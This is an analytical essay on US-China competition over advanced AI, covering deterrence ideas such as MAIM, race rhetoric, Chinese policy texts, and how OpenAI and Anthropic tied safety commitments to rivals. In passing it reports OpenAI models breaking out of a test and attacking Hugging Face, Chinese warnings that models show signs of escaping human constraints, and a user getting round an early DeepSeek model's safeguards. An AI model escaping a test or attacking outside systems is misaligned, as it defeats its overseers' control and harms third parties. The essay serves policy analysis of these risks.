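In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) take the possibility of a decisive advantage seriously but expect rivals to stop anyone from gaining one. They call this idea Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy group; Eric Schmidt used to run Google; and Alexandr Wang co-founded the data company Scale AI.

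Hendrycks and colleagues argue that a government that saw a rival close to superintelligence would fear for its own survival and try to stop the project. It could begin with covert sabotage, move on to open cyberattacks, and as a last resort fire missiles at data centres. Delaney notes in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* that the targets could include the energy supply as well as the computers. If every government expected this response, none would gain by trying to build superintelligence alone. Hendrycks and colleagues think this is safer than an open race, in which officials might accept a double-digit risk of losing control of the AI because they considered defeat even worse.

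MAIM differs from nuclear deterrence in its timing. A nuclear state can deter an attack because it can retaliate afterwards. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* puts this into a formula. Suppose a first strike has a probability π of destroying all the enemy's weapons. The strike costs I to carry out, and if it fails, retaliation costs the attacker D. Striking is worthwhile only if the prize is larger than:

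(I + (1 − π)D) / π

If D is 100 and I is zero, a first strike makes sense only if the prize is worth more than 100 when π is 50%, or more than 900 when π is 10%. Reliable retaliation therefore makes a first strike very unattractive. The paper assumes that a state with AGI would dominate every other state, so the loser of an AI race could not retaliate. Under that assumption, a state has to sabotage its rival's project before the project succeeds.

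Timing the sabotage correctly would require good information. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* argues that a rival's chips, computing power and data centres alone probably do not show how close the rival is to superintelligence, because better software could bring it much closer without new construction. A government might therefore miss a dangerous project or attack a harmless one. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum describe a scenario in which a state fires missiles at a data centre because it wrongly believes its opponent is training the most advanced AI there.

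The threshold for an attack is also unclear. In *Refining MAIM*, David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) applies two basic requirements of deterrence: the defender must communicate a clear red line and credibly threaten to punish anyone who crosses it. He finds that MAIM in its current form does not meet the conditions for stable deterrence.

In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) say they think the most plausible route to dominance is fully autonomous AI research, in which AI systems improve AI without people, rather than today's AI-assisted research. This gives governments a specific change to look for, but outsiders would find it hard to tell when research no longer needed people. AI coding agents already do much of the engineering, and a company could hand over the remaining work gradually.

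Critics also disagree with Hendrycks and colleagues about whether governments would carry out the threat. Patell and Guest place Hendrycks and colleagues at the high end of estimates of the risk of preventive war, and Zachary Burdette and other RAND researchers at the low end. Rendall and colleagues give several reasons for doubt: leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction until it exists, cyberattacks might not stop a large project, and it is hard to imagine either country attacking a nuclear-armed rival over research that looks harmless.

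The United States risked nuclear war in the Cuban missile crisis, and clear signs that AI was rapidly improving itself could lead a government to take a similar risk. Taiwan, which produces a large share of the world's advanced chips, is already a possible cause of war between the United States and China. An AI race would make any crisis there more dangerous.

An attack could also escalate in ways the attacker did not intend. *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025) suggests that the victim's reaction would depend on how important the damaged AI was to its armed forces. A government might intend a limited strike on one research project, but its rival might see the strike as an attack on its military. In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, Wildeford and Delaney fear confrontations more dangerous than the Cuban missile crisis, partly because the rules are much less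 clear.

The American government has not settled its own rules either. According to *AI Security Priorities* (2026), no office in Washington is responsible for extending deterrence to AI. Officials would have to decide how the country should respond to the theft of a model, sabotage of a data centre or coercion of AI company staff. Until they do, China will find it hard to know which actions would provoke the United States.

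Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that better defences could make the problem worse. If AI companies became very good at stopping hackers and spies, a government that wanted to stop a project would have only missiles left. They also argue that improved chips and software would eventually let developers do without huge data centres, which are the easiest targets. They therefore expect deterrence to be temporary, but still think it deserves study because even a temporary halt could give researchers and governments time to prepare.

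Hendrycks and Khoja reply that states will want to sabotage each other's AI projects whether or not anyone endorses it. A state with the only superintelligence could probably dominate its rivals, and Russia, for example, would not rely on an American promise to use it peacefully. In their view, governments can either leave this impulse unmanaged or make it more predictable. The original proposal therefore includes communication and verification between the rivals, and it would put data centres in rural areas, where an attack would not kill civilians. This is the best argument for MAIM, but it makes deterrence depend on some of the cooperation that an agreement not to race would also need.

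### Why a decisive prize makes racing dangerous

Katzke and Futerman accept, without trying to prove it, that superintelligence would be decisive. They also assume that governments are rational, well informed and mainly concerned with survival. They argue that anyone who accepts these premises should be afraid of racing.

If superintelligence could defeat a nuclear deterrent, an American project to build it would threaten the survival of China and Russia. Either country might prefer a limited attack on American data centres or chip factories to permanent defeat. Katzke and Futerman see only three ways in which the United States could race without a significant risk of war:

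- **Its rivals do not understand the stakes.** But then they are not racing for superintelligence, and the United States has no reason to race against them.
- **It hides its progress.** This is unlikely to work, because the project's energy use, construction, supply chains and researchers would give it away.
- **Its rivals think they can win.** They might then keep racing instead of attacking, but the race would have to be very close, so the United States would have no spare lead to spend on safety.

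Better security would not solve the problem. China could keep up if its spies could steal the research, but security that stopped them would give China more reason to attack.

In AI, the security dilemma means that Americans may see their project as a defence against dictatorship while China has reason to see it as a threat. Dario Amodei has written that democracies should use AI to achieve "robust military superiority" and perhaps an "eternal 1991", a reference to the year the Soviet Union collapsed. Even commercial research can look threatening. Patell and Guest cite a study of how Chinese military researchers reacted to AlphaGo, the Google DeepMind system that beat the best human players of the board game Go. The researchers repeatedly linked the company's abilities to American state power. Such suspicions are hard to dispel because the civilian and military uses of general-purpose AI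 look almost the same.

People who believe superintelligence would be decisive should also be more afraid of losing control of it, because an AI that could overpower any army would threaten its own makers if it escaped. Katzke and Futerman add that AI would probably be decisive only if it improved very quickly, since rivals could otherwise catch up or intervene. Rapid improvement would leave researchers little time to develop new methods of control. Even if they kept control, the few people in charge of the system would have enormous power over their own country, which could destroy democracy in the United States even if the race was meant to protect it.

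Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum explain how speed weakens safety work. They borrow a simple model from the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith, in which AI is safe as long as its capability stays within a range that developers know how to handle. Tests can show when a system is about to leave that range, but this helps only if developers are willing to stop, and in a race they may not be. If a race makes AI progress twice as fast, researchers also have half as long to study each generation of systems.

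Alignment research would not remove every danger, either. A dictator could misuse an AI that followed instructions perfectly, and people could gradually hand over so many decisions to AI systems that they lost control of their institutions. Preventing these outcomes takes laws, treaties and public debate, which governments cannot speed up as easily as software development.

Rendall and colleagues combine these arguments into what they call the triple risk of a race: being overtaken, starting a war and losing control of AI. Racing is meant to reduce the first risk, but it increases the other two. It may not even reduce the first, because an American race could push China to try much harder. They also question how Aschenbrenner's plan would end. The United States would have to reach superintelligence without provoking an attack, and then either intimidate China into accepting its rules or disarm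 it with acceptable losses.

This criticism applies only to a race for a decisive advantage. Katzke and Futerman point out that the United States can seek a general lead in technology without trying to be the first to build superintelligence. Selling better AI products or using AI to make factories more productive would not create the same fear.

One objection to restraint is that the other country might race anyway. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum do not say what the United States should do if it were certain that China would race regardless, but they consider such certainty unrealistic because each country's decision affects the other's. Katzke and Futerman see the race as a trust dilemma. They think racing would be so harmful that even imperfect verification could give each country enough confidence to hold back.

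They go too far, though, in suggesting that a treaty would probably need little enforcement because rational states would have no reason to cheat. A government that thought it could control superintelligence would still be tempted to cheat, and cheating would become easier as better software reduced the computing power required.

Patell and Guest propose that the United States reassure rivals, even if it gets ahead, by demonstrating restraint, which means convincing other countries that it would not use powerful AI to threaten their survival. Such a promise is hard to believe because the consequences of breaking it, such as a damaged reputation, might seem trivial to a country that could dominate the world. The leaders who made the promise could also change their minds or lose office.

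But the promise does not have to be completely convincing. China might doubt that a decisive advantage is possible, that the United States will get one, or that it would use one to destroy the Chinese state. If Beijing gave each of these a 50% chance, assuming the ones before it were true, the chance of all three would be 12.5%. If American actions reduced the last figure to 20%, the overall chance would fall to 5%, which might be low enough to make an attack unattractive. Supporters of winning first could also try to reassure China in this way, although talk of military superiority would undermine the effort.

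### The beliefs that divide the three positions

Much of the disagreement comes down to four factual questions. The table shows the answer that makes each position most convincing.

| Question | Winning first | Threatening sabotage | Avoiding the race |
|---|---|---|---|
| Would the first superintelligence be decisive? | Yes | Governments must at least think so | Possibly, which makes racing more dangerous |
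| Could a country race and keep control of its AI? | Yes, with a large enough lead | Probably not | Probably not |
| Could rivals detect and stop a project? | No, or not in time | Yes | They could detect it well enough to check a promise |
| Would China hold back if the United States did? | No | Yes, under threat | Yes, if it trusted the United States enough |

Amadori and colleagues group experts into doctrines, mainly by whether they think superintelligence would be decisive and whether people could control it. Those who hold the dominance doctrine expect it to be both decisive and controllable. Those who hold the extinction doctrine also expect it to be extremely powerful, but predict that people would lose control of it. Those who hold the replacement doctrine expect AI to take over many jobs without overturning the military balance or ending civilisation. They have little reason to race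 for superintelligence or to bomb a rival's data centres, and may see US-China competition in AI as an ordinary economic contest.

Experts remain divided on both points. Rendall and colleagues cite a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers. More than half saw at least an even chance that technological progress would become over ten times faster within five years of AI surpassing people at most tasks. Forty percent saw at least an even chance that power-seeking AI systems would emerge by 2043. The researchers gave these opinions before much of the recent progress, and neither figure is evidence of whether a faster country could overcome a nuclear deterrent.

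Other evidence bears more directly on whether the two countries are racing. In 2025 Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum saw relatively little government investment in frontier AI. Researchers still moved between countries, and many developers published their models' weights, which a government in an all-out race would probably have stopped. Rendall and colleagues add that the US government has repeatedly loosened its chip controls, for example by allowing Nvidia to sell H200 chips to China under certain conditions. Officials who were sure that the first superintelligence would decide everything would have little reason to let a rival buy the hardware to build it.

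## What official and company texts say about a race

American politicians and executives often talk about an "AI race" that one country will win. Chinese officials also describe AI as a contest, but their main plans are about industry, chips and economic growth and contain little about superintelligence. Researchers who study these texts disagree about whether China is racing toward superintelligence or Americans have largely imagined that it is.

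### The American language of winning

In September 2026, Trump declared "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" while playing down calls to slow AI development (Rendall and colleagues). The same month, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent warned that "nothing else would matter" if China won the race (Gonzalez, *US ramps up China rhetoric ahead of upcoming meeting*, 2026).

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, Yi-Ling Lu, Coleman Snell and Shakeel Hashim traced how talk of an AI race spread in "When the Chips Are Down", an April 2026 paper on technology companies as power brokers. Lu retells much of it in Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*. American fears began in 2017, when the Chinese government set a goal of becoming a world leader in AI by 2030. That year, Sam Altman told US intelligence officials that China had started an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions of dollars in government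 funding to keep up. One official later concluded that this was a sales pitch.

US officials have changed what they mean by winning the AI race. Some of President Joe Biden's officials believed that the first country to build AGI could gain lasting dominance, so they tried to keep advanced chips from China. David Sacks, formerly Trump's chief AI adviser, said that winning means "the world runs on the American technology stack, rather than China's", which is a reason to sell chips abroad. Another Trump adviser, Sriram Krishnan, dismissed the idea of imminent AGI as a distraction. Because officials have used talk of winning to justify both withholding chips and selling them, a speech about winning is weak evidence that the government is pursuing superintelligence.

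Lu's evidence is mostly public statements, contracts, donations and job moves. For example, Alexandr Wang of Scale AI told a congressional subcommittee that China was spending three times as much on AI as the United States. His company won a $249 million defence contract in 2022. In its 2025 comments on the planned AI Action Plan, OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times and in every policy proposal, including one to loosen copyright limits on training data. Rendall and colleagues compare this lobbying to earlier cases in which groups exaggerated foreign threats when they had inside information and something to gain.

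The evidence shows that companies had access to policymakers and a motive to promote the race. It can't show that the executives were insincere, or that officials would have chosen differently without them. Lu accepts that some of the executives are true believers. People worried about AI safety also promoted the idea of a race. Dario Amodei argued for tighter chip controls so that China would not build powerful AI first. Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), a foundation concerned with catastrophic risks, funded two research organisations that helped shape Biden's policy. It is also the main funder of Transformer.

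### The race as an argument against regulation

In *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025), Gilad Abiri, a law professor at Peking University, examines how the race became an argument for weaker rules. He calls this reasoning the "Regulation Sacrifice," the view that each extra month of speed adds more to national security than any reduction in risk from oversight.

Abiri draws on speeches, congressional hearings and companies' comments on the government's AI Action Plan. Senator Ted Cruz said the way to beat China was to "outrace them in innovation" instead of burdening developers with European-style rules. OpenAI argued that state regulations could harm American competitiveness and national security, and Google wanted federal law to override state laws on frontier models. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation, which supporters said the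 country needed to avoid losing to China, but it did not become law.

Opponents of California's SB 1047 used the same argument against the 2024 bill, which would have required safety tests before companies released powerful models. According to Lu, a website funded by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz warned that the bill would "let China take the lead on AI".

Abiri chooses quotations to illustrate the argument and does not measure how common it is. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026) is more systematic. It uses thematic analysis, in which researchers read transcripts and group the ideas that recur, to study Senate hearings on AI oversight from 2023 and 2024. One such idea was "AI nationalism", the belief that American AI companies are doing necessary work that promotes the country's culture, values and interests. Altman, for instance, linked American values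 to lightly regulated AI by talking about small businesses. The hearings are a good sample for studying lobbying but a poor guide to what the witnesses privately believed, because they were addressing senators who might regulate them.

Abiri argues that the Regulation Sacrifice makes sense only if three assumptions are true:

- A burst of speed produces a lasting lead.
- Safety rules slow innovation substantially.
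- Getting ahead without safeguards makes the country safer overall.

Abiri disputes the first claim by noting that the performance gap between American and Chinese models fell from 9 percent to 2 percent in thirteen months. But Chinese models were still about half a year behind in late 2026, which weakens this evidence. Abiri disputes the second claim by citing companies that found clear rules helpful and environmental standards that encouraged electric cars. Those examples show that some regulation can help an industry, but they don't measure how much time a company would lose by testing a frontier model for months.

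The third assumption is the most doubtful. If a company removes safeguards against helping people make biological weapons, its model becomes more dangerous even if it stays ahead of every Chinese model. If thieves or spies copy the model, the country loses its lead and still faces the danger.

People who believe in a race do not always oppose safety rules. In his farewell address in January 2025, Biden said that America must lead the world in AI and that the technology needed safeguards. Democrats in Congress have argued that well-designed rules could strengthen American leadership. In 2023 Amodei told Congress that pausing American development would hand power to adversaries, but three years later he announced Anthropic's slowdown.

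### What Chinese texts emphasise

AI Plus, China's most comprehensive national AI plan, concentrates on spreading AI across industries. Its most urgent aims are to boost the economy and deal with demographic problems. According to Lu, it does not mention AGI or superintelligence. The five-year plan of March 2026 says that China will "explore development paths for general artificial intelligence", but the Chinese term can also mean "general-purpose AI", which suggests a tool with many uses more than a machine that can match people at most mental work.

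China presented its Global AI Governance Action Plan at the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2025. Wang and Jiang, research assistants at Fudan University, say that the plan has since moved global governance from principles towards institutions, training and practical projects. They are mainly concerned that a few countries and companies control computing power, data and technical standards while developing countries struggle to get access. The United States published its own AI Action Plan at about the same time, and its first line said that the country was "in a race to achieve global dominance in AI".

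Chinese leaders sound more competitive when they address a domestic audience. In 2018 Xi told the Politburo, the Communist Party's senior leadership, that China should "occupy the high ground" in core AI technologies. In April 2025 he urged officials to master high-end chips and basic software. Yu (2026), who heads a state research academy, repeated Xi's view that faster AI development is a strategic question for China. The article, *准确把握人工智能发展前沿与竞争格局* ("Accurately grasping the AI frontier and the competitive landscape"), appeared in Qiushi, the party's theory journal. Zhou (2026), in *从技术变革到全球治理，人工智能的发展态势与秩序构建* ("From technological change to global governance"), described an escalating contest between models and listed tests on which Chinese models beat particular American ones.

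Unlike the domestic texts, an English-language commentary for China-US Focus describes China as a defender of global AI security that does not see itself as a strategic competitor. The domestic texts are probably better evidence of policy, since Chinese officials and companies look to them for guidance. But the contest they describe is over chips, industries and test scores. Abiri goes too far in writing that party leaders present AI as a "zero-sum contest for national survival". In the speeches he quotes, Xi only called AI a strategic technology and warned of "unprecedented risks and challenges".

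In November 2026 Qiushi published an essay that treated loss of control as a serious danger, *如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战* ("How to respond to the practical challenges of global AI governance") (Qing, 2026). Qing wrote that frontier models already showed signs of escaping human constraints. Qing warned that in an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, AI might develop unintended goals and even threaten human survival, and that no country could deal with such risks alone.

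Qing also blamed unnamed countries for repeatedly imposing export controls and forming exclusive clubs. In Qing's view, these policies had damaged trust between the great powers and made it harder for them to cooperate on military AI and joint risk assessments. On 27 November a shorter article on the journal's website, Qiushi's *人工智能全球治理面临哪些现实挑战* (2026) ("What practical challenges does global AI governance face?"), repeated the warning about human survival but left out the criticism of export controls.

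State and party outlets had published similar warnings earlier in the year. In January, People's Daily, the party's main newspaper, printed a conversation between one of its commentators and Zeng Yi, a researcher at the Chinese Academy of Sciences. *为何全球关注超级人工智能* ("Why the world is paying attention to superintelligence") covered how to stop competition from leading to a loss of control (Peng and Zeng, 2026). Zeng said it would be better to slow down a little and build a solid foundation for safety (People's Daily, 2026). The English version, China Daily's *Superintelligence development* (2026), was subtitled "Better slow than sorry".

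In July, after OpenAI models broke out of a test and attacked the model-sharing platform Hugging Face, Qiushi's website published *谁来背人工智能可能失控这口“锅”？* ("Who should take the blame if AI gets out of control?"; Zhong, 2026). Zhong wrote that a growing number of people saw loss of control as a real risk. Zhong blamed the American government for paying too little attention to safety, but said that stopping AI development was not the answer.

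The party's theory journal probably would not print a warning about human survival if China's leaders considered the subject off limits. The essay is therefore good evidence that Chinese officials can openly discuss loss of control, but it is little evidence of what they would give up to prevent it. The warnings also serve a diplomatic purpose by presenting China as responsible and the United States as reckless. Tsinghua CISS notes that American talk of existential risk also benefits Silicon Valley companies, by making them look like essential partners in controlling the danger. The warnings may still be sincere.

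### Whether China is racing to superintelligence

Ó hÉigeartaigh, a professor at Cambridge, is the best-known critic of the claim that China is racing. In "The Most Dangerous Fiction", which he first circulated in 2025, he concluded that the story of a Chinese race to superintelligence is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors" (quoted in Rendall and colleagues). Another of his articles is headlined *China isn’t racing to artificial general intelligence — but U.S. companies are*.

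He thinks China's part in the race is a fiction. But in a passage quoted by Amadori and colleagues, he calls it plausible that AI could at some point allow the leader to keep its advantage indefinitely.

Lu supports this view with evidence of what China has done. The government has made no concerted effort to centralise computing power, which she considers necessary for a serious state-led AGI project. Z.ai had raised about $2 billion, while Microsoft alone had invested $13 billion in OpenAI. Several leading Chinese scientists also doubt that larger language models will lead to AGI. Zhu Songchun and Andrew Yao, for example, think AGI would need a body to interact with the physical world.

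The opposing view is that China is racing, regardless of its stated plans. The historian Ferguson (2026) sees two "barely controlled AI races", one between companies and the other between the two superpowers. The heads of DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba have all said they want to build AGI, and Alibaba's chief executive has called it the company's primary objective. China is also trying to make its own advanced chips. Zhou describes new AI computing centres clustering in China's energy-rich regions under a national programme to move computing there.

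Most of this evidence has more than one explanation. A country racing to superintelligence would want its own chips, but so would a country that feared losing access to American ones. Low spending might mean that China does not want to race, or that it cannot afford to. Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI, a safety consultancy in Beijing, told Lu that it would make little sense for Chinese labs to bet everything on computing power. China might therefore behave differently if it had more chips and capital. Beijing's reluctance to let companies buy Nvidia's H200 chips is some evidence against an all-out sprint, although a government planning for a longer race might also want to protect its own chipmakers.

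The disagreement is partly about what "racing" means. Chinese companies are trying to build more capable models, and their government wants them to succeed. There is much less evidence that the government is trying to reach superintelligence first in order to dominate other countries. This distinction matters for predicting how Beijing would respond to an offer of mutual restraint. It matters less to an American company considering a slowdown, because Chinese competitors could catch up whatever their motive.

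Official texts cannot settle whether China is pursuing AGI. The United States did not announce the Manhattan Project, and China could likewise leave a secret AI project out of its public plans. But public plans guide ministries and local governments, so the absence of AGI from AI Plus suggests that most Chinese officials have not been told to pursue it.

Abiri notes that China has no equivalent of America's open hearings and published company comments, so researchers have to infer its leaders' intentions from public statements and rule changes. American lobbying is much easier to document, which may make the race look more like an American invention than it is.

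Intentions can change too. Leopold Aschenbrenner predicted in 2024 that the Chinese Communist Party would come to recognize the importance of AGI, and the Qiushi essay suggests that people close to the party now take the possibility of an intelligence explosion seriously. A government that does so might decide to slow down, but it might also decide that it has to reach one first.

### How a mistaken belief could start a race

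Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2018), in *An AI race for strategic advantage*, warned that talk of a race could make conflict more likely and encourage developers to neglect safety. A collection of essays from Cambridge's Bennett School (2026) raises the same concern. Its central warning, according to Computer Weekly's *Martha Lane Fox and other experts see AI arms race as damaging*, is that the idea of an arms race can become self-fulfilling whether or not it is accurate.

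The trust dilemma shows how this could happen. With the payoffs used earlier, a state holds back only if it thinks its rival is more than 50% likely to do the same. Suppose China's leaders put the chance of American restraint at 60%, so they are willing to hold back. American leaders have heard for years that China is racing and put the chance of Chinese restraint at only 40%, so the United States races. China sees this, lowers its estimate to below 50% and races as well. American leaders now have good evidence that China will race, though China was willing to hold back until the United States raced.

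People who think the two countries are in a prisoner's dilemma have less reason to worry about rhetoric, because correcting the false belief would not help in that case.

Export controls may have started a cycle of this kind. Paul Triolo argues in The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* that American concern about the misuse of AI turned into concern about China. Washington then decided to help American companies pursue AGI while slowing China down, and introduced sweeping chip controls in October 2022. Phenomenal World (2025) judges that Biden's restrictions were at least as likely to have spurred Chinese innovation as to have contained it. Rhodium Group's *The Real Stakes of the AI Race* describes a "snowball effect", in which harsher American measures lead China to look for leverage elsewhere, possibly in the Taiwan Strait.

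Cai Cuihong, deputy director of Fudan University's Center for Global AI Innovative Governance, thinks China has so far been trying to catch up with closed American models. She argues that if Washington put more pressure on Chinese models, the contest would shift to building a global ecosystem of open models.

China set its goal of AI leadership in 2017, and Xi called for taking the high ground in 2018, so the controls cannot be the whole cause. They may have made an existing ambition more urgent.

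Race language can also weaken the people who argue for caution. Samm Sacks, a China specialist at the research organisation New America, was in Shanghai when Washington published its AI Action Plan. A Chinese participant at a meeting there said the plan's opening line made things very hard for people in China advocating safety guardrails. In Washington, conservatives accused Senator Bernie Sanders of "schmoozing" with Chinese officials after he called for international cooperation on AI at an event with two Chinese scientists. These are only two incidents, but they show how competitive rhetoric can make safety dialogue politically risky in both countries.

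Talk of a race does not always prevent dialogue. Bessent issued his warning weeks before a planned meeting between Trump and Xi. Months earlier, the Wall Street Journal had reported that the two governments were considering official talks on AI, with Bessent leading them.

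## How companies and regulators behaved under competition

To blame rivalry with China for a race to the bottom, we need evidence that a company or government weakened its safeguards because of competition, and that the competitor was Chinese. There is good evidence that leading American companies weakened some of their promises in 2025 and 2026, partly because of competition. There is much less evidence that they had China in mind. Some companies also became more careful in 2026 while still competing hard.

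### Safety promises that depend on rivals

OpenAI and Anthropic both have safety policies that take their rivals' behaviour into account. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (version of 15 April 2025) sets two levels for dangerous capabilities, such as helping someone make a biological weapon. A model at the "High" level needs adequate safeguards before release, and one at the "Critical" level also needs them during development. But if another company releases such a model without comparable safeguards, OpenAI says it "could adjust accordingly the level of safeguards that we require". It would first have to confirm what the rival had done and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It would also have to announce the change and remain more careful than the rival. Fortune (2025) reported that the clause drew criticism as soon as it appeared.

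Under these conditions, OpenAI could follow rivals in lowering its safeguards, but it had to keep them stronger than theirs. Suppose we score safeguards from 0 to 10, with OpenAI at 8 and a careless rival at 3. OpenAI could drop to just above 3, and if the rival then fell to 2, OpenAI could drop again. If every company followed the same rule, none could undercut the others, so the danger comes from developers that have made no such promise.

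The condition about overall risk also leaves a gap. If a dangerous model is already free to download, another that gives the same help may add little risk. But several companies could each conclude this about their own models, and the small increases would add up.

The clause refers only to "another frontier AI model developer", without naming a country. A Chinese release could trigger it. *Red Lines* (2026), a report from the Center for a New American Security, counts at least seven Chinese developers that publish the weights of highly capable models. The timing also fits a response to Chinese competition, since DeepSeek had startled American companies three months before the clause appeared. But a careless release by an American company would also trigger it. The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities* mentions reports that OpenAI had greatly shortened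 its safety reviews since GPT-4, its leading model of 2023. Shorter reviews are consistent with a race, but they don't show which competitor OpenAI was hurrying to beat.

Anthropic made a larger change in February 2026, when the third version of its policy dropped the general pledge to pause development. Since 2023, the policy had implied that Anthropic would pause if it could not keep the risks of its models acceptably low. Williams and Freund point out in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* that this promise always had an exception for reckless competitors. In the first version, the exception covered only an extreme emergency. In the second, it applied if a rival was close to a dangerous capability without equivalent safeguards.

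The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) in force since 8 July has an appendix of commitments that depend on competitors. These commitments concern "highly capable" models, such as those that could fully automate the work of a large team of top researchers.

| Situation | Anthropic's commitment |
|---|---|
| Anthropic has or will soon have such a model, and clearly no competitor will soon | Delay as needed until it can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained, or no longer has a significant lead |
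| All competitors that have or will soon have such a model can show strong safeguards | Delay as needed until its own safeguards are at least as good |
| A close competitor has weak safeguards | No promise to delay |

The bottom row describes the situation people have in mind when they fear a race. Anthropic says it would still strongly consider a pause in that situation, but it has not committed to one. It also promises to make a significant effort to match any competitor's safeguard that works much better than its own and is no more burdensome to adopt. That could produce a race to the top, but only for precautions that are not very burdensome.

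Williams and Freund say Anthropic used to start from strict safeguards that it could loosen if competitors were careless, but now starts from weaker ones that it will tighten if competitors do the same or if it has a clear lead. It kept all the protections already in place and weakened only its promises about future models.

### Whether China was the reason

Competition was clearly one of Anthropic's reasons for easing its safety restrictions. The company argued that if it paused while others continued, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that an executive told TIME that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". But Anthropic also wrote that the situation it feared "has not yet arisen". It was preparing for a careless competitor and did not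 claim that one had already forced it to change.

*Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (Karnofsky, 2026) gives the fullest explanation of Anthropic's new policy. Holden Karnofsky led the work on the policy and had pushed for the change for about a year. He thinks some companies "not terribly far behind the frontier" would see a pause by Anthropic as an opportunity, but he declines to name them. The description fits Chinese companies and several American ones.

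Karnofsky says the main purpose was to fix faults in the old design. To meet its requirements for the next level of capability, Anthropic would have had to protect its models from state-backed hackers. He saw no way to do that within about two years without pausing development, potentially for years, or restricting its models so heavily that the effect would be similar. Declaring that a model had reached the level could have badly damaged the company, which put enormous pressure on staff to conclude that their models were less dangerous or their safeguards better than they were. Karnofsky doesn't think they gave in, but a strict promise can make a company's risk assessments less reliable if keeping the promise would be ruinous.

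American competitors were probably enough to cause the change, while Chinese ones alone might not have been. If every Chinese company disappeared, Anthropic would still face OpenAI and Google, and its argument about falling behind would be almost as strong. If the American competitors disappeared instead, Anthropic would be about half a year ahead of the best Chinese models. It might then have to delay a dangerous model under its own policy, unless it decided that half a year was too short to count as a significant lead.

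Investors are another possible source of pressure. In early 2026 Anthropic raised $30 billion at a valuation of $380 billion, and OpenAI raised $110 billion at a valuation of $730 billion, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #69*. People who pay such prices expect rapid growth, which a long pause would threaten even without a competitor. Karnofsky says he wants the most risk reduction for each unit of "business pain". The large investments are evidence of a motive, but nothing in his account suggests that investors asked for the new policy.

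China's government also matters because it might steal American companies' models. Anthropic recommends that the whole industry protect its most capable models against the strongest attackers outside a credible safety regime. Members of such a regime would not need to protect their models from each other, so if China joined one, American companies could need less of the security that Karnofsky found so expensive.

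### Chinese promises and tests

Chinese developers have made similar promises but specified less about when they would stop. In May 2024, leading Western companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul. Zhipu, now Z.ai, was the only Chinese company to join them, although the organisers had approached others. AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* reports that seventeen Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Tencent, signed a domestic version that December, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments.

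*DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises* (Singer, 2025) compares the two documents and finds similar and sometimes identical wording. In both, companies promise to red-team their models (attack them to find severe dangers), be open about what the models can do, and set up teams responsible for safety. The Chinese version is more detailed about data security and includes a line on open-source models. It lacks the Seoul version's main feature, a commitment to set red lines for dangerous capabilities and plan what to do if a model crosses them.

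Singer suggests red lines seemed too restrictive when Beijing was trying to show it welcomed AI, after an earlier crackdown on technology companies had done lasting damage. If that is right, the omission had more to do with China's economy than with fear of losing to the United States. The Chinese promises do have stronger official backing. An industry alliance guided by the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology organised them, and a pledge the alliance made in 2019 and 2020 later became the basis for binding rules on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes.

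The Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed research institute, and Concordia AI, a consultancy, have since developed a framework closer to the American companies' policies. AI45Lab's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* sorts dangers into four domains, including misuse and loss of control. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026), last updated in February, applies it to five dangers. This research is useful, but neither organization can make DeepSeek or Alibaba hold back a model.

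Testing in China has also expanded. Concordia's newsletter, AI Safety in China, reports that a think tank under the industry ministry added frontier risks to its safety benchmark in February. In July, the newsletter announced a new version of Concordia's own risk-monitoring platform and reported that several models had crossed a key threshold. AI Safety in China also reports that a major state-affiliated think tank tested coding models and found that most lacked sufficient safeguards against use in cyberattacks. The same think tank accepted that AGI could escape human control but gave the risk medium-to-low priority because it considered such an escape unlikely in the near term.

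It is harder to establish whether Chinese safeguards are weaker than American ones, and by how much. Singer notes that users could easily get around the safeguards of an early DeepSeek model, which reportedly gave one of them a recipe for methamphetamine. After OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, the company's chief executive, Clement Delangue, told the UN Security Council that his team first tried to defend itself with closed American models, but their safeguards blocked the work. The team then used an open Chinese model, as Roytburg (2026) recounts in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*. This suggests that the Chinese model had looser restrictions, which would help attackers as much as defenders. But Delangue's company depends on open models, and a single emergency is weaker evidence than running the same tests on models from both countries.

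Even good safeguards do little once users can alter a model's published weights. Chinese companies still publish weights partly because of commercial pressure, since open models attract foreign users. Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* says that text and general-assistant services earn these companies little at home and that foreign demand drives their growth. DeepSeek is a partial exception. It is now partly state-owned and has no conventional business model, but it still intends to publish its weights. A race to superintelligence isn't needed to explain either case, and Chinese companies would probably still compete for foreign customers if Washington and Beijing were on good terms.

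### The break-outs of 2026

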